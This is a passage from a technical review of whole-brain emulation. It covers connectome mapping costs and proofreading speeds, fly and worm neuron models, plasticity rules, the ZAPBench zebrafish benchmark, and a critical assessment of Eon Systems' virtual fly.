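The size of that saving depends on the starting point. Schons gives the new speed as about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour, which implies that the old speed was 800. If the new speed refers to an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain of 5 × 10¹¹ cubic microns would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years of 2,000 hours each. That is only a 27-fold saving on Wellcome's 100,000 person-years, because Wellcome had assumed a starting speed faster than 800 cubic microns an hour.

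Google Research reported in 2026 that training on artificial neuron shapes from a model called MoGen reduced reconstruction errors by 4.4%, which would save 157 person-years of labour on a mouse brain. If labour falls in proportion to errors, the total would be about 3,600 person-years, similar to the earlier estimate. The agreement is reassuring, but both figures probably rest on the same calculations, so they aren't independent.

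PATHFINDER's result calls for caution because it comes from one high-quality dataset, and Zanichelli and colleagues say it still has to hold up on others. Google's *Improving Connectomics by an Order of Magnitude* (2018) also reported a roughly tenfold gain and aimed for full automation, yet eight years later *ConnectomeBench2* (2026) still calls proofreading the rate-limiting step. Brown, Farkas and colleagues, who wrote the later paper, have released 716,485 decisions by expert proofreaders from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly data, which should help developers train better tools and test them on more than one species.

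### What a map would cost

The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent projects on small animals such as flies and larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. Schons calculates that for a billion-dollar map, each neuron would have to cost about $10 for a mouse and $0.01 for a human. At those prices, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $700 million and mapping a human's 86 billion would cost $860 million, so the targets are about right.

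The fall from $16,500 to $100 is weaker evidence about mammals than it seems, because mouse neurons are larger and have more branches. Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron for rodents. The price would then have to fall at least a hundredfold for a mouse and about a hundred-thousandfold for a human, if human neurons cost no more than mouse neurons.

According to Schons, Wellcome estimated in 2023 that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, and take up to 17 years. E11 Bio (2024) predicted that its barcodes would make whole-brain mapping at least 100 times cheaper, although this is a developer's forecast about its own product. Schons's 2026 essay first describes a path to a full mouse map in about five years for $100 million, but later puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions"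 and each further one in the tens of millions.

Labour costs account for much of the uncertainty. Wellcome's figures imply that a person-year of proofreading costs between $70,000 and $210,000. Zanichelli's team assumes outsourced proofreaders earn $10 an hour, or about $20,000 a year. With PATHFINDER's 3,700 person-years, proofreading a mouse brain would cost about $75 million at the low wage and between $260 million and $780 million at Wellcome's rates. Wellcome's imaging costs bring the total to roughly $300 million to $1 billion. The higher of Schons's two estimates is therefore plausible if PATHFINDER works as well on a whole brain as it did on one block. The $100 million estimate also requires much cheaper imaging.

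Schons multiplies the mouse figures by 1,000 to estimate that the first map of a human brain would cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions. His optimistic estimate for the first complete human emulation is also tens of billions, less than the first map alone. The two estimates are consistent only if mapping becomes much cheaper first.

### Engineering, unless the scan misses a molecule

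The main obstacles to getting from a fly connectome to a mouse connectome are scale and cost. Because the tissue is dead, a project can run many microscopes in parallel and take years over it, whereas recording from a living brain has to stay within the animal's limits. On the scale for scientific maturity, mapping the wiring gets a strong grade for worms and flies, because every step works and engineers know how to make most of them faster. For mammals it gets a grade near the top of the mixed range. Every step has worked on a cubic millimetre, but nobody has yet stained, sliced and imaged a whole mouse brain at this resolution without losing important parts of it.

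This verdict covers only wiring, and an emulation may need more. Suppose a team spent a billion dollars on an electron-microscope map of a mouse brain, and modellers then found that they could not predict how its neurons behave without knowing the locations of certain ion channels, the proteins that let charged atoms through the cell membrane. The images would not show these channels. Schons warns that modellers might need hundreds of different molecular labels to model a neuron's activity accurately.

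Researchers could reduce this risk by keeping the slices on tape or silicon wafers, which sometimes lets them stain and photograph the slices again. Methods that strip away each layer with a knife or ion beam don't allow this. Expansion microscopy also allows repeated staining, and one group has used it to image up to 15 targets. But no one has recorded hundreds of proteins across a whole brain of any size, and every extra colour adds to the data. Zanichelli's team calculates that imaging a human brain in a year would produce 600 terabits a second in greyscale and 18,000 in 30 colours, before compression.

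If emulation requires hundreds of labels in the same brain, scanning gets a weak grade, because nobody has yet made a necessary step work. If it needs only a dozen or so, scanning is still mostly an engineering problem. The experiments that Zanichelli's team proposes for small animals could show how many labels are needed. Funders who want an emulation, and not just a wiring diagram, should wait for those results before paying to scan a whole mammalian brain.

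A team that made a mistake scanning a mouse brain would lose money and several years, but it could scan another mouse and use what it learned to build a generic emulation. If a scan destroyed a particular person's brain without recording a molecule that helped to store their memories, the loss could be permanent, because no other brain would contain the missing information.

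## Turning a wiring diagram into a working model

To turn a connectome into a working model, researchers need rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs and how its connections change with experience. They can guess these rules for a fly well enough to predict some of its behaviour. But nobody can yet work out the rules from a scan of any animal's brain. This structure-to-function problem is the largest scientific gap in the emulation programme.

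### A neuron in two equations

Neuroscientists call the simplest common model of a spiking neuron "leaky integrate-and-fire". The model neuron sums its inputs up to a firing threshold, while some of the total leaks away. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a fruit-fly brain out of 127,400 such neurons and about 50 million synapses. Two equations govern each neuron i:

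dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is the input it is receiving. The first equation pulls the voltage towards its resting level plus the current input. The second makes the input fade. When another neuron j fires, the model waits 1.8 milliseconds and then adds a weight to gᵢ:

wⱼᵢ = Nⱼᵢ × sⱼ × W

If vᵢ reaches the threshold, neuron i fires, and its voltage returns to rest and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

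| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the fly model | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nⱼᵢ | Number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i | Different for each pair | The connectome |
| sⱼ | Whether neuron j excites (+1) or inhibits (−1) | One value per neuron | Software that guesses each neuron's chemical signal from the microscope images |
| V_rest | Resting voltage | −52 mV | Earlier fly studies |
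| Threshold | Voltage at which the neuron fires | −45 mV | Earlier fly studies |
| T | Time the voltage takes to leak away | 20 ms | Earlier fly studies |
| τ | Time the input takes to fade | 5 ms | Earlier fly studies |
| W | Effect of a single synapse | 0.275 mV | Fitted by the modellers |

Suppose one neuron has 100 synapses onto another. When the first neuron fires, g jumps by 27.5 millivolts, but it fades so quickly that the receiving neuron's voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts, peaking some 9 milliseconds later. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so the receiving neuron doesn't fire. If two such neurons fire together, their effects add up to 8.7 millivolts and the receiving neuron fires.

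Of these values, only the synapse counts come straight from the wiring map. Every neuron in the model has the same threshold, leak and recovery time, although real neurons differ in all three. The model also leaves out the shapes of neurons, the direct electrical connections between them and the slower chemical signals that spread beyond synapses. Its neurons don't fire until something stimulates them.

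More detailed models divide a neuron into compartments and give each type of ion channel its own equation. Schons says that such a neuron often has millions of parameters. Few direct measurements exist to set them, so more realistic equations leave modellers with more numbers to guess. In a 2024 worm model described by Zanichelli and colleagues, the modellers checked five of 136 neurons against single-cell electrical recordings and chose parameters for the rest by grouping them by function. Schons points out that 1980s computers could run a couple of thousand simple neurons, more than enough for a worm, so a lack of computing power does not explain why nobody has a good worm model.

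### Feeding and grooming in the fly

Shiu's team tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, a motor neuron called MN9 helps extend its proboscis, the tube it eats with. The team chose W so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9's response to sugar was so built in, but it still depended on the wiring. MN9 responded in every run with the real connection weights, but in only 1 run out of 100 after the team shuffled the weights at random.

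The team then applied the same model, with the same W, to the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one group through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate this neuron, despite the similar synapse counts, and recordings from real flies matched this prediction. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancelled the second group's signal. This is good evidence that simulating the whole network can reveal effects that the direct connections alone don't show, although the team had not yet tested the three inhibitory neurons in a living fly.

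Shiu and colleagues checked 164 of the model's predictions against experiments, and 91% were right. The predictions were about fairly coarse questions, such as whether a neuron responds to sugar or whether silencing it makes a fly less likely to feed. The 91% figure does not measure how closely the model's firing rates match a fly's, and the team does not expect the absolute rates to be accurate.

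About two-thirds of the predictions came from a single experiment. The researchers genetically engineered flies so that light would switch on one type of neuron at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. Of 106 types, the model predicted that 11 would move it, and 10 of those did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106. However, only 14 types had any effect, so answering "no" every time would have been right about 92. Excluding this experiment, the model's accuracy was 84%.

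The model's errors are also informative, because they point to what it leaves out. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but the model failed to predict this. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, so it probably works by stopping that neuron from inhibiting others. In the model, all neurons start out silent, so there is no inhibition to stop. The model also failed to predict the importance of a cell type called Usnea. Shiu's team suspected that Usnea uses neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the model omits. Blocking a gene needed to make neuropeptides, in Usnea alone, had the same effect on feeding as silencing Usnea completely.

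Changing W by 30% in either direction left accuracy between 85% and 88%, so the results do not depend on its exact value. They depend much more on which neurons the model treats as excitatory and which as inhibitory. About a quarter of the fly's neurons appear to use glutamate, which can have either effect, and the model treats all of them as inhibitory. When the team made them excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false-positive rate in the proboscis experiment rose from 1% to 16%.

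Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 of the model's 127,400 neurons. The model thus successfully predicts short chains of activity from a sense organ to a muscle, but its accuracy figure does not measure how well it would reproduce the rest of the fly's brain, most of which stayed inactive throughout.

### Why many models fit the same recordings

A model of a fly's brain with a few hundred parameters per neuron would have tens of millions of parameters. Fitting these to recordings would not determine their values, because many settings can match the same recordings.

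In the fly equations, for example, if a modeller doubles the strength of every synapse and also doubles the gap between resting voltage and threshold, every neuron fires at exactly the same moments as before. Even with a perfect record of every spike, the modeller could not tell which version was right. Yet models that match the same recordings can behave differently once something changes. If a drug raised every threshold by 2 millivolts, the version with the smaller gap would become quieter than the other.

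Unrecorded neurons make the problem worse. If neurons A and B always fire together, A might be driving B, or an unrecorded third neuron might be driving both. A wiring map can rule out some explanations, for instance by showing that A has no synapses onto B, but usually several remain. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, call realistic spiking networks "necessarily underconstrained" even when modellers use all the available data on connections.

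Existing recordings miss much of the brain's activity. Most come from calcium imaging, in which active neurons glow as calcium enters them. Calcium levels change more slowly than voltage, so individual spikes often blur together. Voltage imaging is faster, but its signals are weaker and it cannot yet cover a whole brain. The table gives some of the best results listed by Schons and by Zanichelli and colleagues.

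| Animal | Share of neurons recorded | Pictures per second | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, moving freely | About 50% | 1.7 | Sessions of 16 minutes |
| Larval zebrafish, calcium imaging | About 80% | About 1 | Too slow to separate spikes, and the head is fixed |
| Larval zebrafish, voltage imaging | 25% to 33% | Over 200 | Data from a single fish |
| Adult fly | Roughly the upper third of the brain | 8 to 12 | Air-filled tubes scatter the light |
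| Mouse | About 1% | About 20 | Light cannot reach most of the brain |

Some motor neurons in young zebrafish fire 40 to 50 times a second during a burst, and a microscope that takes one picture a second blurs all those spikes into one measurement. The worm is difficult to record because its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls, and software loses track of which neuron is which. So recording 300 neurons in a worm can be harder than recording tens of thousands in a fish that holds still.

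Longer recordings would help, but perhaps not enough. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 project by Simeon and colleagues, who trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms without using a wiring map. The networks could predict activity about 20 seconds ahead. If the error kept falling with more data along the same trend, extending the predictions from roughly 20 time steps to 180 would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Even then, the networks would predict only a couple of minutes of activity in an animal with 300 neurons.

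### Filling the gaps with a task or a few recordings

If modellers know what a circuit is for, they can use that knowledge in place of some recordings. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) did this for the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the team combined wiring data from two electron-microscope scans with gene-activity data, which helped them decide which connections excite and which inhibit. The fly's visual system repeats a small circuit, so the team could copy it across 721 columns to make a network of about 45,000 neurons.

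Each neuron in this network has a voltage that rises and falls smoothly, and it signals to its neighbours continuously rather than in spikes. Neurons of the same type share parameters, such as how quickly they respond and how strongly their synapses act on each of the other types. This reduced the number of unknowns to 734, according to Shiu and colleagues. The team then showed the network clips from an animated film and adjusted the unknowns until a separate program could read the direction and speed of motion from the network's activity.

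The team did not train the network on recordings from flies, yet many of its neurons behaved like the real ones. Some responded only when a spot got brighter and others only when it got darker. The cell types that detect direction in a real fly also did so in the model. This match broke down when the team altered the wiring or the signs of the connections, so it depended on the connectome as well as the task.

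This approach depends on knowing the task. Researchers have studied motion detection in flies for decades and can state in a sentence what the circuit should compute. Nobody can do the same for most of a fly's brain, let alone a human's. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) offers a way to begin when the task is unknown. Seung used the wiring of six cell types in the fly's visual system to predict that they help the fly see shapes. Predicting an untested result is a fairer trial of the method than explaining a known one, but the prediction still needs experiments to confirm it.

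Modellers could also combine a complete wiring map with recordings from a small number of neurons. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) tested this in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, using artificial networks in which they knew the right answer. They created a "teacher" network to stand for a real brain, and a "student" with the same connections but unknown properties for its individual neurons. When they trained the student only to do the teacher's task, it could often do so with quite different internal activity, despite having the same wiring. But when they also trained it to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, it often predicted the activity of the other neurons correctly too.

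This is encouraging for large brains, which researchers may be able to map but not fully record. But the student started with the teacher's exact connection strengths, which modellers of a real brain don't have. They can only estimate those strengths roughly, by counting the synapses in a scan and estimating their sizes. A real brain also contains signals that these artificial networks lack.

### Switching neurons on to see what happens

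An experimenter who switches on neuron A and sees neuron B respond can be fairly sure that A affects B, whatever the unrecorded neurons are doing. Pospisil and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, propose using such experiments to measure how strongly each neuron in a fly influences the others, and they call the result an effectome. A fly has about 140,000 neurons, so there are nearly 20 billion ordered pairs to test, but only about 0.01% of them share a synapse. If neurons without a shared synapse have little direct effect on each other, experimenters could concentrate on the two million or so pairs that have one.

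Work on the worm casts doubt on that assumption. In a 2023 study, Randi and colleagues used light to activate single neurons in the worm's head while filming the rest, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons, about a quarter of all the ordered pairs in the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the signals often differed from what the wiring would predict. Many fast effects depended on the packets in which neurons store neuropeptides. These molecules can drift to neurons that have no synapse with the one that released them. Biologists have identified 461 pairings of worm neuropeptides and receptors, and an electron-microscope map shows none of them.

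The worm and fly results are not directly comparable, because the two studies tested different things. Shiu's team asked whether strong stimulation of a sense organ would reach particular neurons in two well-studied circuits, whereas Randi's team measured influences across much of a nervous system. A model could easily do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second. The animals also differ, since worms rely unusually heavily on signals outside synapses and only a few of their neurons seem to spike. Still, the fly neuron Usnea appears to use neuropeptides, which suggests that signals outside synapses are a problem in flies too, to some extent. Zebrafish have more than 100 known neuropeptides.

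The worm study shows that an accurate connectome can be an incomplete description of even a tiny nervous system whose wiring has been known since 1986. It does not show that emulation is impossible, because drifting molecules follow physical rules that a model can include. Modellers would need to know which neurons release each molecule and which have receptors for it, so the scan would need more molecular labels.

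### Plasticity rules

The models described so far have fixed synapses, but real synapses change over several timescales at once.

| Timescale | What changes | State of the science |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages and spikes | Good equations, uncertain parameters |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | Synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use | Standard models exist |
| Minutes to hours | Synapses change strength more permanently | Formulas match laboratory experiments, but may not hold in a behaving animal |
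| Days to weeks | Synapses form and disappear | No reliable rules for a whole brain |

A widely used formula for the minutes-to-hours row depends on the order in which two neurons fire. If the sender fires a time Δt before the receiver, the synapse gets stronger:

Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊)

If it fires Δt after the receiver, the synapse gets weaker:

Δw = −A₋ e^(−Δt/τ₋)

The two A values set the size of the change, and the two τ values set how close together in time the spikes must be. The rule is meant to strengthen a synapse when its signal might have helped cause the next spike. To add this rule to the fly model, a modeller would need four new numbers for each type of synapse, and a connectome provides none of them. Real synapses also follow different versions of the rule depending on the chemicals around them. Dopamine, for instance, can determine whether a change happens at all.

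These rules are hard to measure because scanning destroys the brain, so researchers cannot scan it again a day later to see which synapses have changed. They can follow living neurons in a dish, where they control the stimulation, but those neurons might not behave as they would in a brain. Over longer periods, learning also depends on sleep, stress, hormones and the production of new proteins, which simple formulas leave out.

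One proposal is to grow neurons of known types in a dish, stimulate each in a particular way, then preserve it and measure how its molecules have changed. Each neuron would provide one measurement. One author, who relied on an AI system for much of the arithmetic, estimated that a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. The figures are very rough, and nobody has checked them against a real project.

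No one knows how many measurements it would take. If a brain had 1,000 types of neuron, and experimenters tested each with ten patterns of stimulation in ten chemical environments at ten points in time, they would need a million measurements. Testing ten different starting states and repeating everything ten times would raise that to a hundred million. Researchers could make far fewer measurements if many types followed the same rules. If the rules were much the same from person to person, researchers could also measure them once and reuse the results for every brain they scanned.

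Current whole-brain models mostly leave out plasticity. Schons says that no existing model has all the components he considers necessary, which include plasticity, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial dataset on plasticity in larval zebrafish. For the newest fly model, Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, connected his model to a simulated body. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) lists learning, plasticity and internal states such as hunger among the features the new model largely lacks.

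### Does emulation require understanding first?

Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that researchers could copy a brain from its parts without understanding how the whole brain thinks. The fly results give this some support. Shiu's team recovered much of the known circuitry for feeding and grooming from the synapse counts, whether each connection excites or inhibits, and one adjustable number, without programming in a theory of either behaviour.

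But the team needed a lot of prior knowledge, including which neurons respond to sugar and which one lifts the proboscis. They set W using an earlier finding about feeding. They could tell that the model was wrong about Phantom and Usnea only because experiments had already shown what those neurons do. In a part of the brain that nobody understands, a wrong model might produce just as much activity without anyone noticing the error.

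Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains might learn, thinks that people will probably understand the brain's main algorithms before they can emulate it. He has cited Koene, the neuroscientist at Carboncopies, in support of the view that understanding has to come first. The argument is strongest when a model needs fixing. If an emulated mouse does nothing but shake, the fault could be a missed ion channel, a wrong sign or a bad plasticity rule, and the researchers would have millions of neurons to search. Unless they knew what each part was for, they couldn't test the parts one by one and would have to compare the emulation with the original brain, piece by piece.

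For small animals, that comparison may be possible. Zanichelli and colleagues propose experiments that would record neural activity and map the wiring in the same animal. If a model built from these data went wrong, researchers could look for the first neuron whose activity differed from the recording. With data this detailed, they would need to understand that neuron and its inputs, but they would not need a theory of the whole brain that explained, for example, how a fish decides to hunt.

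The data have to come from one animal, because 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex. Either worms don't need precise wiring, in which case modellers could be less careful too, or other changes in each worm compensate for the differences. If they do compensate, averaging the wiring of several worms could undo this and produce a network that works like none of them. The best way to find out which explanation is right is to use matched datasets, which combine activity and wiring from the same animal. The most promising one comes from a larval zebrafish. Researchers have recorded its activity and are still reconstructing its wiring.

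The harder part of the plan is getting from fish to people. Zanichelli and colleagues hope to learn from small animals how a neuron's shape and molecules determine its behaviour, then apply this to mammals, whose brains nobody can record in full. This could work if evolution has kept the relevant machinery much the same. A given ion channel should behave similarly wherever it occurs, so a model built from ion channels might transfer well. A statistical shortcut that works for fish neurons might not, especially for neuron types that fish lack. Researchers could test the method on pieces of mouse brain for which they have both recordings and wiring before relying on it for a human.

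Sandberg and Bostrom may be right about worms and flies, where data can substitute for much of the understanding. Byrnes's view looks more plausible for a human brain. Researchers will have recordings from only a tiny fraction of its neurons, so when an emulation goes wrong they will often have nothing to compare it with. They may not be able to find the fault without a theory of what the faulty region does.

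### A weak grade for the science

The science gets a weak grade because nobody can yet reliably set the parameters of individual neurons from a scan, and nobody has plasticity rules that let a whole-brain model learn as the animal does. An emulation needs both as well as a wiring diagram, so the strong grade for mapping the wiring of worms and flies cannot compensate.

The less ambitious goal of emulating a fly's brain with fixed synapses would earn a mixed grade. In several circuits, a connectome, a few borrowed parameter values and some fitting gave good predictions. Researchers might reach this goal within a few years by adding neuropeptides and more realistic resting activity. But an emulated person would have to learn in order to do research, so the weak grade is the one that matters for AI safety.

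A convincing reason to raise it would be a model of an individual fish or fly that correctly predicts how most of the animal's neurons respond when experimenters switch others on, and still does so after the animal learns something new.

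## Milestones from worm to mouse, and the record of past programmes

No team has built a model that passes that test, so funders have to judge progress by smaller milestones. Emulation seems to have many of these, since researchers can work up from worms and flies to mice and people. But it earns a strong grade only if reaching one milestone is good evidence that researchers can reach the next, and the record so far gives reasons to doubt this.

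### Where each animal stands in late 2026

Most of the figures in the table come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The entries on fly and zebrafish wiring are from 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded | Best models | What the models can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | Complete, in about ten animals | About half the neurons, while crawling | BAAIWorm, with 136 neurons and a body | Crawl in a zigzag towards a chemical |
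| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain, 166,000 with the nerve cord | Complete, in a male and a female | Single neurons in the upper third of the brain, the rest more coarsely | Shiu's whole-brain model and Lappalainen's model of motion vision | Predict which neurons matter for feeding and grooming, and how cells respond to motion |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, full proofreading unfinished | About 80% of neurons, about once a second | Forecasting models, and models of single circuits | Forecast about 30 seconds of activity, and reproduce some eye and swimming reflexes |
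| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons near the surface | Models of the visual cortex | Predict how neurons respond to new films |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, under 0.0001% of the brain | A few hundred neurons at most | Supercomputer simulations with estimated wiring | Show that a computer can run a network of this size |

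In 2026, mapping has advanced most in the fly. In June, *Nature* published a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Earlier maps were "kind of a brain in a vat", says one of the neuroscientists behind the new map in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. The new map also shows which muscles and organs the neurons connect to. In September, a team led by the Janelia research campus in Virginia published a map of a male fly's nervous system. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, count over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections in this map, the largest finished for any animal.

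Work on the zebrafish has gone more slowly. In September 2025, Zanichelli's team expected a connectome of the most thoroughly recorded fish in "a year or so". A year later, Januszewski and Jain still described a fully proofread zebrafish map as upcoming. But their team has released a preliminary version of Fish Fire&Wire, the closest thing to a matched dataset for a whole vertebrate brain.

The mouse and human models are much further from emulation. The model that predicts responses to new films is a neural network trained on 900 minutes of recordings from mouse visual cortex. It was built without a wiring map, so it is a simulation in this report's sense. A human-scale model of the cerebellum had 68 billion neurons and reproduced a reflex that steadies the eyes. It ran 578 times slower than real time, and its modellers sampled the connections from statistical distributions because nobody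 has mapped the real ones.

### ZAPBench

The most developed public test of whole-brain models is the Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark, or ZAPBench. For *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) recorded 71,721 neurons in a six-day-old zebrafish for about two hours. They held its head still, left its tail free and showed it nine kinds of visual scene. In one, stripes drifted forward beneath the fish, which tried to swim along with them. Electrodes picked up signals from its tail, and a computer adjusted the stripes as if the fish were really moving.

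The microscope took a picture of the whole brain every 0.9 seconds. A model sees either 4 pictures (about 4 seconds) or 256 pictures (about 4 minutes) and has to predict the next 32, or roughly half a minute. Its score for each step ahead is the mean absolute error:

MAE = average over all neurons and test times of |predicted activity − recorded activity|

Activity here means the rise in a neuron's glow above its usual level, as a fraction of that level. If a neuron brightens by 10% and the model predicted 8%, the error is 0.02. Modellers train on 70% of the recording from eight of the nine scenes and do not see the ninth until the final test.

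The first models tested on ZAPBench mostly beat simple guesses, but by less than one might hope. One such guess is each neuron's average response to whatever is on the screen, regardless of the fish's recent activity. When models saw only 4 snapshots of brain activity and had to predict 32 steps ahead, only 53 of 120 runs beat this guess. With 4 minutes of context the models did better, and most of them did about equally well. One of these used no information about other neurons when predicting each neuron's activity, so a model can do well on ZAPBench without representing any of the brain's connections.

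Scores have improved since then, partly because AI systems now write the models. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a program that searched possible models and found one that beat every published model except at predicting one step ahead. On that task, the best human-made model has an error of 0.0182 and took 36 hours to train on 16 high-end chips. *Aster* (2026) reports that another AI system matched this score with 1/190 of the computing.

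It is hard to say how good 0.0182 is. Part of the brain's activity is random, so even a perfect model would make some errors, and nobody knows how many. The average also depends on how many neurons each scene excites. Scores from other datasets don't help either. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports a next-step error below 0.02, but its model predicts a different quantity, the probability of a spike.

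A more serious problem for emulation is that a model with low error may not work as the brain does. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, tested this on a virtual zebrafish whose 36 neural units follow known equations. They trained models on its responses to three patterns of motion and held back a fourth. An automated search found models that predicted responses to the first three patterns better than any standard method, but these models failed on the fourth and had the wrong connections between units. When the team gave the search a map of which units were connected, it found models that also predicted responses to the fourth pattern and closely matched the true connection strengths.

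The team also scored the true equations with the visual input removed. The equations predicted activity less accurately than assuming it would stay at its recent average, because the virtual circuit goes quiet without input. A benchmark that leaves out part of what an animal senses could therefore rank the right model below a trivial one. ZAPBench reduces this risk by letting models use information about the visual scene, but nobody recorded what the fish smelled or felt.

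A virtual fish with 36 units is a much easier case than a real one with about 100,000 neurons, and a real connectome will contain errors. Still, the experiment suggests a good use for Fish Fire&Wire. Modellers could fit the same model twice, once with the fish's real wiring and once with shuffled wiring, then test both on a scene neither has seen. If the real wiring gave clearly better predictions, that would be progress towards an emulation, whereas a lower error on ZAPBench alone might only be progress in forecasting.

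### Eon's fly

In early 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body. Eon planned to emulate a mouse within two years, although nobody has mapped a mouse's brain.

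Eon's technical account, published on 10 March, describes a more modest result. The simulation repeats four steps. First, events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons. Shiu's brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds. Next, software converts the activity of a few output neurons into commands for the body. Finally, the body moves, which changes what the fly senses next.

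Most of those output neurons are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. A fly has over 1,000 of them, but Eon uses only a handful. Two steer, one sets the walking speed and others trigger grooming. A motor neuron, MN9, controls feeding. None of them moves a leg directly. Separate programs do that, and their developers had already trained them to imitate real flies' movements. Eon compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine.

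The comparison is fair, but it also shows that little of the visible behaviour comes from the brain model. The realistic walking comes from the trained programs. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. They also fed the activity of a separate vision model into the brain model, but they call this input somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. A short conventional program that sent the same few commands could probably produce a similar video.

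Shiu's team had answered this kind of doubt by shuffling the connection weights, but Eon's account describes no such test of the embodied fly.

The minimum requirements that Zanichelli's team set in 2025 give a more exact verdict.

| Requirement | Eon's fly | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate connectome | A proofread map of a female fly's brain, without direct electrical connections | Yes, for chemical synapses |
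| Approximately all neurons | 127,400 in Shiu's published model, or about 140,000 by Eon's account | Yes at the original 90% threshold, unclear at the revised 95% |
| Diverse cell types | Neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit | No |
| At least point neurons | Point neurons | Yes |
| Timescale of spikes | Individual spikes, with the body updated every 15 milliseconds | Yes |

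So the brain model falls just short of the minimum for an emulation. The embodied fly is further off, because its movements come from programs that copy a fly's outputs without reproducing their causes. The new female connectome suggests that Eon left out the circuits that contribute most to a fly's movements. Its wiring indicates that the neurons controlling a body part usually get their strongest input from sensory neurons in the same part, while the central brain has only a weak influence. Experiments have yet to confirm this, and The Transmitter notes that anatomy and measured function have disagreed before in both flies and worms.

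Eon lists most of these limits itself. It calls the fly a work in progress and a demonstration, and warns against treating it as proof that wiring alone can recover all of a fly's behaviour. But the announcement reached many people who will never read the technical account. Criteria for a minimal emulation had already been published, but no one could apply them before the claim spread. Eon is now drafting a framework for grading the fidelity of emulations and plans to ask others for comments. Such a framework would be useful, but it would be more credible if it were written by people who were not building the models.

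### Forty years with the worm's wiring

Sceptics of emulation cite an older example, the worm *C. elegans*. White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, and forty years later nobody has emulated it. The sceptics argue that if 300 neurons are too many, it seems absurd to plan for the human brain's 86 billion.

The most complete attempt is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its 136 neurons have realistic shapes and 14 types of ion channel. They drive a soft body with 96 muscles, and the body's movements change what the worm senses. The virtual worm crawls in a zigzag towards an attractive chemical, and it has trouble moving forward if the modellers remove its synapses. Its neural activity also resembles recordings from real worms, but the modellers tuned the synapses to produce that resemblance, so it is weak evidence that the model is right. BAAIWorm also has fewer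 than half of a real worm's neurons, so it falls well short of a minimal emulation.

Advocates reply that researchers had the worm's wiring long before they had anything else they needed. Even the wiring diagram was incomplete as a record of any one worm, because White's team combined images from five animals, including a larva and a male. Biologists could not switch worm neurons on with light until 2005, and they had no set of coloured labels that identifies nearly every neuron in a living worm until 2021. Neural activity is still hard to record in a crawling worm because its body keeps bending. Zanichelli and colleagues add that the available data are scattered across many laboratories in different formats, and that no single laboratory has all the skills to build a full model.

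This explains much, but not everything. Randi's team found that signals in the worm often don't follow the wiring, and better recordings of moving worms would not have resolved that mismatch.

The worm may be a poor first step. Only a few of its neurons seem to spike, so learning how they work teaches a modeller less about a mouse than one might expect. Models of the fly have passed more tests than models of the worm, even though a fly has over 400 times as many neurons. The failure with the worm is therefore weaker evidence against emulating larger animals than sceptics suppose, and success with it would also be weaker evidence in favour.

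The zebrafish should help to settle the argument, because its neurons spike and a microscope can record most of them while the fish holds still. If modellers still cannot predict a fish's activity with good recordings and a finished map of that same fish, advocates will no longer be able to blame the difficulty of recording.

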